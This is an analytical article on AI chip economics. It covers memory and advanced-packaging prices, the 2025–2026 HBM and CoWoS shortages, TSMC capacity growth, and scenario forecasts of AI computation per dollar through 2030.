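Whether value has moved from the logic die to packaging also depends on what counts as packaging. HBM stacks are made with advanced packaging, and memory and packaging together rose from 71% to 78% of component spending. If HBM counts as packaging, value has moved away from the logic die, but memory makers received most of the increase. These figures exclude the chip designer's margin, so they cover only about a fifth of what a buyer pays for a B200.

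### Memory and packaging prices in 2026

The estimates above predate the largest price increases. Memory makers use the same factories for HBM and ordinary DRAM, but they usually fix HBM prices for a year at a time. Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 prices in May 2025, when buyers had more bargaining power, and initial prices were well below those of 2025, according to TrendForce research in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. Ordinary DRAM then became scarce. By January 2026, analysts expected its average price to rise that year by 54% at Micron, 78% at SK hynix and 116% at Samsung, and HBM prices to rise far less (S&P Global (2026)).

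Memory makers have a reason to prefer ordinary DRAM to HBM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that a wafer of server memory has earned more than a wafer of HBM since the first quarter of 2026. HBM will take about 22% of DRAM wafers at the end of the year but supply only about 9% of the bits. A wafer of ordinary DRAM therefore yields nearly three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, so HBM has to sell for a much higher price per bit to be worth making.

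Forecasts of how much HBM prices would rise in 2027 increased during 2026. In August, the bank UBS expected the average price to rise by 79%, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026). By late September, TrendForce expected a rise of 121%, according to 박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. Part of the expected price rise comes from a shift to HBM4, which costs more than HBM3E, so the price of any one type would rise less than the average.

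The investment bank Cantor heard at a trade fair in August that SK hynix was charging Nvidia about $32 per gigabyte for HBM4, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40 (박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). These figures come from conversations, not contracts. The $32 price is about twice what Epoch AI assumed for HBM3E. At that price, the 288 gigabytes in a Rubin package would cost about $9,200, more than the production cost of a B200.

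Packaging may become more expensive too. In October, 许's *报道：台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压* relayed a report in Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that TSMC was considering raising advanced packaging prices by 10% to 20%. TSMC had not confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. A 20% increase would add $220 to the cost of a B200, far less than the increase in memory prices.

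A package like the B200's would cost about $9,000 to produce if HBM cost $32 per gigabyte, packaging cost 20% more and the yield were 98%. HBM would account for 68% of the total and the logic dies for 10%, so halving the cost of the dies would save only 5%.

One response is to use less memory per accelerator, as Nvidia may do by fitting Rubin Ultra with shorter stacks. A stack of 8 memory dies costs 10% to 20% more per gigabyte than a stack of 12, because the cost of the base die is spread over fewer memory dies. Switching from 12 to 8 would therefore cut the memory bill by 20% to 27% but reduce capacity by a third. The same number of memory dies would also supply 50% more accelerators, which matters more to Nvidia than the saving if it can sell everything it makes.

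Nvidia told customers that servers with its Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). Morganbesser (2026), in *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%*, attributes the increase to the cost of memory. Suppose the HBM in a $35,000 B200 became $2,900 more expensive and Nvidia raised the price by 15%, or $5,250. Its gross margin would fall from 82% to 77%, but its gross profit per accelerator would rise by $2,350. The actual gain is probably smaller, because servers also contain ordinary memory, which has become more expensive too.

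### Which part was scarce in 2025

Prices rose mainly because suppliers could not meet demand. Epoch AI estimated that the same four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers (3- to 5-nanometre nodes). A later version of the estimate put the shares at 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for advanced logic wafers.

These shares determine how AI chip production can grow. Designers used 10% of the wafers, so they could double their use by outbidding phone and computer makers for another 10%. But they already used 90% of the HBM and had few other buyers left to outbid, so they could increase production only as fast as memory makers expanded.

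The tightest constraint shifted from CoWoS packaging to HBM during 2025. The four designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter but about 85% in the second half, after TSMC expanded it. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Blackwell needed more memory per package, and in December 2024 the United States restricted HBM exports to China, which left more for American designers. The quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones because Epoch AI has to guess from company inventories when each part went into a chip.

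### From 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month to 260,000

TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so the next table uses estimates by analysts and suppliers. Epoch AI compiled the estimates up to 2025 and the lower range for 2026. The rest come from 许, 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
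| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 in earlier estimates, over 130,000 in later ones |
| 2027 | about 200,000 (target), 240,000–260,000 (optimistic) |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

Capacity grew almost ninefold in three years, and suppliers kept raising their estimates. TSMC's own statements fit the later estimates. In May 2026, it said its capacity for CoWoS and SoIC, its die-stacking technology, would grow by more than 80% a year through 2027, Focus Taiwan reported. At 80% a year, capacity would rise from 70,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 126,000 at the end of 2026 and 227,000 at the end of 2027. It is less clear when capacity will reach 260,000 wafers. One source expects this in 2028, and another thinks TSMC could get there in 2027.

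Wafer counts are also a poor measure of output when packages are growing. A wafer holds about ten 5.5-reticle packages but only three 14-reticle ones. If TSMC doubled its monthly capacity from 130,000 to 260,000 wafers and moved entirely from the smaller size to the larger, its output before yield losses would fall from 1.3 million packages a month to 780,000. Their total area would grow by only 53%. At $17,000 per wafer, a 5.5-reticle package costs $1,700 and a 14-reticle one $5,700, which is about 30% more per unit of area. TSMC's planned switch to rectangular panels would remove much of this extra cost.

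HBM could limit output before packaging does. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that memory makers will ship 50% to 60% more HBM, measured in bits, in 2027 than in 2026. CoWoS capacity would grow at about the same rate if TSMC only met its 200,000-wafer target. If TSMC exceeded that target, there might not be enough memory for the extra packages, unless each package used less. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, also reports that long-term agreements are tying up a growing share of the world's DRAM capacity.

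### Wafers become scarce too

Chen reported that by September 2026 TSMC was short of 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers as well as CoWoS packaging. This is partly because Nvidia, AMD and Google have moved their newest accelerators from the N5 family to N3, a busier node. Epoch AI thinks Apple probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers together.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026. If each had two large N3 dies, and 60% of the dies worked, they would need roughly 27,000 wafers a month, a sixth of TSMC's N3 capacity in June. That share is small compared with AI's share of HBM, but it is a lot to add to a node that phone makers were already using.

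TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Until that capacity arrives, AI companies have to outbid other customers for wafers. Scarce wafers also make density more valuable, because a node that fits more computing on each wafer lets TSMC supply more accelerators, even if the cost per transistor does not fall.

### Relief from Intel, Amkor and ASE

Packaging is the easiest of the three shortages for other companies to relieve, since few can make leading-edge wafers or HBM. In July, TSMC's chief executive still described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight", while outside packaging companies were expanding (Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, 2026). AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and large cloud companies are turning to the American packaging company Amkor and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, and that chip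 designers are also considering Intel.

The leading packaging firms were also full by October, and orders were spilling over to smaller ones, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？* (2026). ASE, the largest of TSMC's Taiwanese packaging partners, had record quarterly revenue. New production lines take time to add because the wait for packaging equipment is seven to nine months or more, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

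Expensive memory raises the cost of using an inexperienced packaging supplier. With HBM at $15 per gigabyte, a B200-sized package made at the 90% yield reported for Intel's EMIB-T would lose about $340 more in scrapped parts than one made at 98%. With HBM at $32, it would lose about $640 more. Intel would have to charge that much less than TSMC to match its total cost, assuming both yield figures count the same kinds of failure. A designer that cannot get enough CoWoS would probably pay the difference, because each extra accelerator earns far more than $640.

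### Why prices can rise while costs fall

When output is fixed, the price depends on what buyers will pay and hardly at all on production cost. Suppose suppliers can provide parts for only six million accelerators, and buyers would take eight million at $30,000 each but six million at $35,000. Sellers can charge $35,000 whether each accelerator costs $6,400 or $5,500 to make, so they keep the $900 saving. If demand grows in the meantime, the price rises even though the cost has fallen.

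An improvement lowers the price only if it brings more accelerators to market. Raising packaging yield from 79% to 98% produces 24% more accelerators from the same dies, memory and interposers, so it can help buyers even during a shortage. Halving the cost of a die does not help them if HBM limits production, but a more efficient design that needs less memory for the same work can.

Scarcity also determines which company earns the profit. In 2025 most of it went to Nvidia, and memory makers are now demanding a larger share. HBM4 is more expensive to make than HBM3E, but that alone would not explain prices doubling. To a buyer, higher prices look like slower technical progress, even if the hardware keeps improving at the same rate.

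The effect would reverse if supply caught up with demand. At a 50% gross margin, a B200 that costs $6,400 to make would sell for $12,800, less than half its reported price, without any technical improvement. TrendForce expects HBM to remain scarce through 2027, so a fall of that size is unlikely before 2028.

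## Forecasting how much AI computation a dollar will buy

A forecast of computation per dollar has to cover the market as well as the engineering, because prices can rise while costs fall. It also depends on whether gains from sources other than new process nodes can continue, which is the fourth premise of the industry's argument. Past growth is the natural starting point, but it includes some gains that can't be repeated.

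### The 49% trend

Epoch AI's estimate of 49% growth a year covers 24 kinds of accelerator sold between 2023 and 2025. For each quarter, it divides the combined peak speed of everything sold, in bit-operations per second, by what buyers paid:

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

Each product counts in proportion to the money spent on it. In constant 2025 dollars, a dollar bought about 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth is 36% to 66%.

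Almost all of the growth came from the shift to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. This table, calculated from Epoch AI's spending data, shows the average alongside Blackwell's share of spending.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
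| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. In the last quarter of 2025, with the move mostly complete, it rose by only about 2%. Fitting a line through all twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year, while comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40%.

The next rise in the average depends on Rubin. Nvidia had not recognised any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the average may have been fairly flat in the first half of the year. At an assumed price of $60,000, Rubin would raise the average by about a third once it made up half of all spending, and by about two-thirds if it made up all of it. Trends fitted just before and just after such a rise will give very different forecasts.

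Pricing Google's and Amazon's chips at procurement cost has had little effect on the average so far. Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025 and supplied 11% of the computing power, and leaving them out lowers the average by about 6%. But the effect could grow. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a fifth of spending moved from Nvidia's GB300 to chips priced like the TPU v6e, the average would rise by 30% without technical progress.

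### Why older series show slower growth

Epoch AI's earlier estimates are mostly lower. The first four rows below give yearly growth rates converted from doubling times in its study of 470 GPUs, and the fifth comes from the announcement of its hardware database.

| Series | Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations per dollar | 33% |
| GPUs used for machine learning, 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations per dollar | 40% |
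| Best GPU in each month, 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations per dollar | 26% |
| GPUs with 16-bit figures | 16-bit operations per dollar | 35% |
| Leading AI chips in the hardware database | cost-effectiveness | 30% |
| Chips sold, 2023–2025 | bit-operations per dollar | 49% |

The number format explains much of the difference. Epoch AI lists 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second for the H200 and 80 trillion for Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300. The H200's price in the sales series is $26,000, and the series' figures imply about $42,000 for the GB300. At those prices, a dollar buys 26% less 32-bit speed with the GB300 than with the H200, but about 55% more 8-bit speed, and 2.3 times as many bit-operations if the GB300 runs at 4 bits.

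The sales series counts the GB300 at its 4-bit speed. Counting only that product at its 8-bit speed instead reduces the fitted growth from 49% to about 40% a year. That is the same rate as for machine-learning GPUs between 2006 and 2021, so the apparent acceleration may come entirely from the GB300's 4-bit circuits.

Weighting also affects the estimates. The older study fits a line through GPU models, counting each one equally regardless of how many were sold. The sales series gives more weight to products that sold more, but it also picks up changes in buyers' choices that have nothing to do with engineering.

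### How earlier forecasts have fared

The simplest forecast extends the trend. At 49% a year, a dollar would buy 7.3 times as much computation in 2030 as in 2025, with a range of 4.7 to 12.6 times based on the trend's confidence interval. This method doesn't require a separate forecast for packaging, but it assumes that when one source of progress runs out, another of similar size will replace it.

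Extrapolation has a reasonable record. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studied how soon transformative AI might arrive, assumed that performance per dollar would double about every 2.5 years around 2025. At that rate, it would have grown 2.1-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. In the sales series, it grew 2.5-fold, or 2.1-fold if the GB300 is counted at 8 bits.

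Epoch AI's 2022 model instead based its forecast on physical limits. In the model, transistors shrank until they reached a minimum size, probably between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, and designers then kept adding cores until each core had as few transistors as it could work with. The median dates for reaching the two limits were 2030 and 2033. After that, the forecast was flat, because the model included no other source of progress.

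The model left out stacked dies. It also gave little weight to larger GPUs, on the grounds that more silicon might improve performance without improving price-performance. That judgment has held up fairly well, since adding a second die did little to increase Blackwell's speed per square millimetre. The predicted ceiling on 32-bit speed has been less useful, since AMD's MI325X, at 160 trillion operations per second, was already within the predicted range in 2024. It is too early to judge the predicted dates.

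The article converts the ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, which is too high to use. That is roughly the total number of operations one such GPU would perform over three years, so the figure would be right only if the GPU cost one dollar. At $10,000 per GPU, the range would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

Another common argument is based on spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading language models grows 5-fold a year, while training costs grow 3.5-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that computation per dollar grows about 1.4-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, training computation would grow only at that rate, and the same increase would take more than four times as long.

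This argument assumes that growth of 1.4 times a year would continue after the spending boom ends, but growth could be faster or slower. Weaker demand would probably force sellers to accept lower margins. A fall in gross margin from 80% to 50% would cut accelerator prices by a factor of 2.5, equal to almost three years of growth at that rate, but it could happen only once. Lower revenue would also leave chip companies with less to spend on research, which could slow later progress. For the argument to hold, packaging has to provide only enough improvement to maintain the average rate. Nobody can check the argument's main prediction yet, because spending is still rising.

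A forecaster can also predict each component separately. One version ignores prices and multiplies the speed of a square millimetre of silicon by the area that manufacturers can produce. If speed per square millimetre grew by 20% a year and production by 30%, the total computing power produced would grow by 56% a year. Packaging then matters mainly because it limits how much silicon manufacturers can turn into finished accelerators. This approach makes the assumptions visible, but it requires a forecast for each component and has no track record comparable to that of simple extrapolation.

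### Which gains can continue

For a component forecast, what matters about a past gain is whether anyone can repeat it and what it costs to do so.

| Source of gain | How it can continue | Likely effect on performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits, sparsity | Mostly one-off | Some gains left, then almost none |
| More silicon per package | As long as packages grow | Small, because cost rises too |
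| Assembly yield, panels | With manufacturing experience | Moderate at first, then limited |
| Margins, memory prices | With supply and demand | Large, but can reverse |
| Denser nodes, better circuits | With each new generation | Steady but slower than before |

Number formats and sparsity have the least room left for further gains. Epoch AI found that the raw number of operations GPUs perform per second had grown by about 20% a year, and that the rest of the performance growth came from new formats and matrix circuits. Designers can still widen low-precision circuits, but only as long as they can remove other circuits to make room.

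Better assembly lowers costs quickly while a process is immature. By the estimates given earlier, raising the packaging yield of a B200 from 79% to 98% cuts its production cost by 14%. Going from 98% to 100% would save less than 2% more. A larger package usually starts with a lower yield, so some of the later improvement just makes up for the initial drop. Panels could make the packaging step much cheaper, but packaging is only about a fifth of the production cost, so halving its cost would save about 10% of the total.

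Market changes can have a larger effect than any of these, but they do not accumulate in the same way. Manufacturers can build on denser transistors in the next generation, while a seller that has cut its margin from 80% to 50% has little room to cut it further.

The fourth premise therefore holds for performance per package, which can keep rising as long as packages grow. Sources of progress other than new nodes look much less dependable for performance per dollar. Better circuits may keep helping, but a forecaster should not assume that yield, formats and margins will each contribute as much again.

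### Three scenarios to 2030

Performance per dollar is a product of a few quantities:

performance per dollar = s × d × (1 − m) ÷ c

Here s is speed per transistor, d is the number of transistors per square millimetre of compute silicon, m is the seller's gross margin, and c is the production cost of the whole accelerator per square millimetre of compute silicon. That cost includes memory, packaging and parts lost in assembly. Package size does not appear in the formula, so a larger package helps only if it improves one of these four terms.

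The table starts from the GB300, which performs 60,000 trillion bit-operations per second with 208 billion transistors on about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon. Its assumed production cost is $8,000, slightly more than that of a B200 with the same amount of memory. All values for 2030 are assumptions, and costs are in constant dollars.

| | GB300 in 2025 | Lasting shortage | Gradual relief | Oversupply |
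|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per billion transistors (trillion bit-operations per second) | 288 | 420 | 500 | 600 |
| Transistors per mm² (million) | 130 | 230 | 250 | 280 |
| Production cost per mm² | $5 | $9 | $7 | $5 |
| Gross margin | 81% | 80% | 72% | 60% |
| Performance per dollar (trillion bit-operations per second) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 13.4 |
| Growth per year | – | 8% | 28% | 57% |

Rubin already performs about 417 trillion bit-operations per second per billion transistors, so the shortage scenario assumes no further improvement in circuits. The forecast transistor densities start from about 200 million per square millimetre for Rubin and apply TSMC's stated gains for N2, A16 and A14. The production costs assume that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) costs about $32 per gigabyte in the shortage scenario, $20 with gradual relief and $12 in an oversupply.

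In the shortage scenario, engineering alone would make performance per dollar 2.6 times as high by 2030, but expensive memory cancels much of that gain. In the oversupply scenario, performance per dollar grows faster than the 49% trend, partly because sellers' margins fall. Lower margins account for about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and without them growth would be 35% a year.

Gradual relief seems the most reasonable single forecast, because manufacturers have several years after 2027 to expand memory production. Demand could still keep prices high. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI-generated text is growing about tenfold a year at current prices, while the capacity to produce it is growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is very uncertain because it relies on total token counts that combine cheap and expensive models.

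The outer scenarios are also more likely than they may look, because memory prices and margins tend to move together. Both are high when demand exceeds supply, and both would fall in an oversupply. A forecaster who treated them as independent would underestimate the chance of a very good or very bad result.

As a rough check, TSMC's roadmap shows a 48-fold increase in compute transistors per package. At the tenfold cost that Tom's Hardware estimated, that is 37% more transistors per dollar each year. Using the N5 baseline lowers the growth to 23% a year, and also assuming that half of the stacked dies hold cache lowers it to 7%. In the middle scenario, transistors per dollar double in five years, or grow about 15% a year, and the rest of the gain comes from speed per transistor.

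### Cost per delivered operation

Peak performance per dollar can differ greatly from the useful work a dollar buys. Epoch AI compared a model of text generation with 111 test runs on Nvidia GPUs. The model fitted the tests best with the hardware at 65% of its peak computing speed and 30% of its peak memory bandwidth, plus a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These losses cut the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The low bandwidth figure partly reflects time spent moving data between GPUs, which the model did not count separately.

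The same hardware can generate far more tokens on some tasks than on others. Epoch AI estimated that all the Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. A shift from short questions to long coding sessions could therefore make each token many times more expensive, even if accelerator prices stayed the same.

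The GB300 offers about 32% more peak bit-operations per dollar than the GB200, but this figure can mislead buyers because both racks have the same memory bandwidth. In Epoch AI's model, before adjustment for the test results, bandwidth limits a GB200 rack until it serves about 870 users with 8,000-token prompts. With fewer users, the GB300's extra computing speed doesn't increase output, and each token costs about 13% more at the prices implied by the sales series. The GB300's larger memory can make up for this when long conversations would otherwise not fit.

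Delivered performance can also improve faster than peak speed. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The comparison uses an index that counts memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic, which Li describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Such gains are partly due to packaging and are easy to miss in a series based on bit-operations.

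Rubin's peak 4-bit speed is 2.3 times the GB300's and 3.5 times the GB200's, but its published gains in efficiency and cost are well above those ratios. Ibarra and colleagues found that it delivers five times the GB200's performance per dollar on the DeepSeek-R1 model. NVIDIA reports 5 to 10 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt across three models. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports token costs 35 times lower than the GB300's, based on NVIDIA's own tests with coding agents.

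The largest of these multiples would be a poor estimate of what most buyers gain. A forecaster can get a better estimate by holding the model, prompt length, response speed and answer quality constant, then tracking the cost of the same work on old and new hardware, both running current software. Training needs a separate measure, such as the cost of a training step on a fixed model, because it uses computing speed and memory differently.

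### Power and buildings

When accelerators get cheaper, the total cost of a data centre falls by a smaller percentage than their price does. Epoch AI describes a site in New Carlisle, built by Amazon for Anthropic, with computing power equal to 700,000 H100s, about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and capital costs of $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. H100s at $26,000 each would account for 52% of that total, while GB300s providing the same computing power would account for 22%. Halving the accelerator price would therefore reduce the total by 26% with H100s or 11% with GB300s.

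Doubling an accelerator's speed lowers the cost per operation more than halving its price does, because it spreads all the costs over more operations. Suppose an accelerator costs $40,000, its share of the building, cooling and network costs $30,000, and its electricity costs $5,000. Halving the accelerator's price cuts the total from $75,000 to $55,000, which lowers the cost per operation by 27%. Doubling its speed at the same price and power lowers it by 50%. As accelerators get cheaper, electricity and cooling make up a larger share of the total, so energy efficiency becomes more valuable, which strengthens the case for new nodes.

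### Total computing power and the price of AI capability

Total AI computing power has grown much faster than performance per dollar because spending has grown too. In Epoch AI's sales data, buyers bought 12 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2023. They spent five times as much, and each dollar paid for 2.35 times as much performance. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about two-thirds of the growth.

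In 2024, spending tripled and performance per dollar rose by 23%, whereas in 2025 spending rose by 63% and performance per dollar by 91%. Computing power can therefore keep growing quickly during a pause in hardware progress if companies spend more. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts growth in the total computing power of newly sold chips at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A forecaster who treated this growth as technical progress would badly overestimate what a fixed budget can buy.

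The price of a given AI capability has fallen faster still. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. For the cheapest models at each score, this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at models whose weights anyone can download, where competition limits profit margins, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. They estimated that better algorithms accounted for about a threefold improvement each year.

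On a logarithmic scale, even hardware progress of 49% a year would account for only a sixth to a quarter of a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in the price of existing capabilities. Those capabilities would therefore keep getting cheaper even if chip progress slowed. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most capable models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and generated more text before answering. Frontier developers use much of the savings from cheaper computation to buy more of it, so chip prices matter more to them than the falling price of last year's capabilities suggests.
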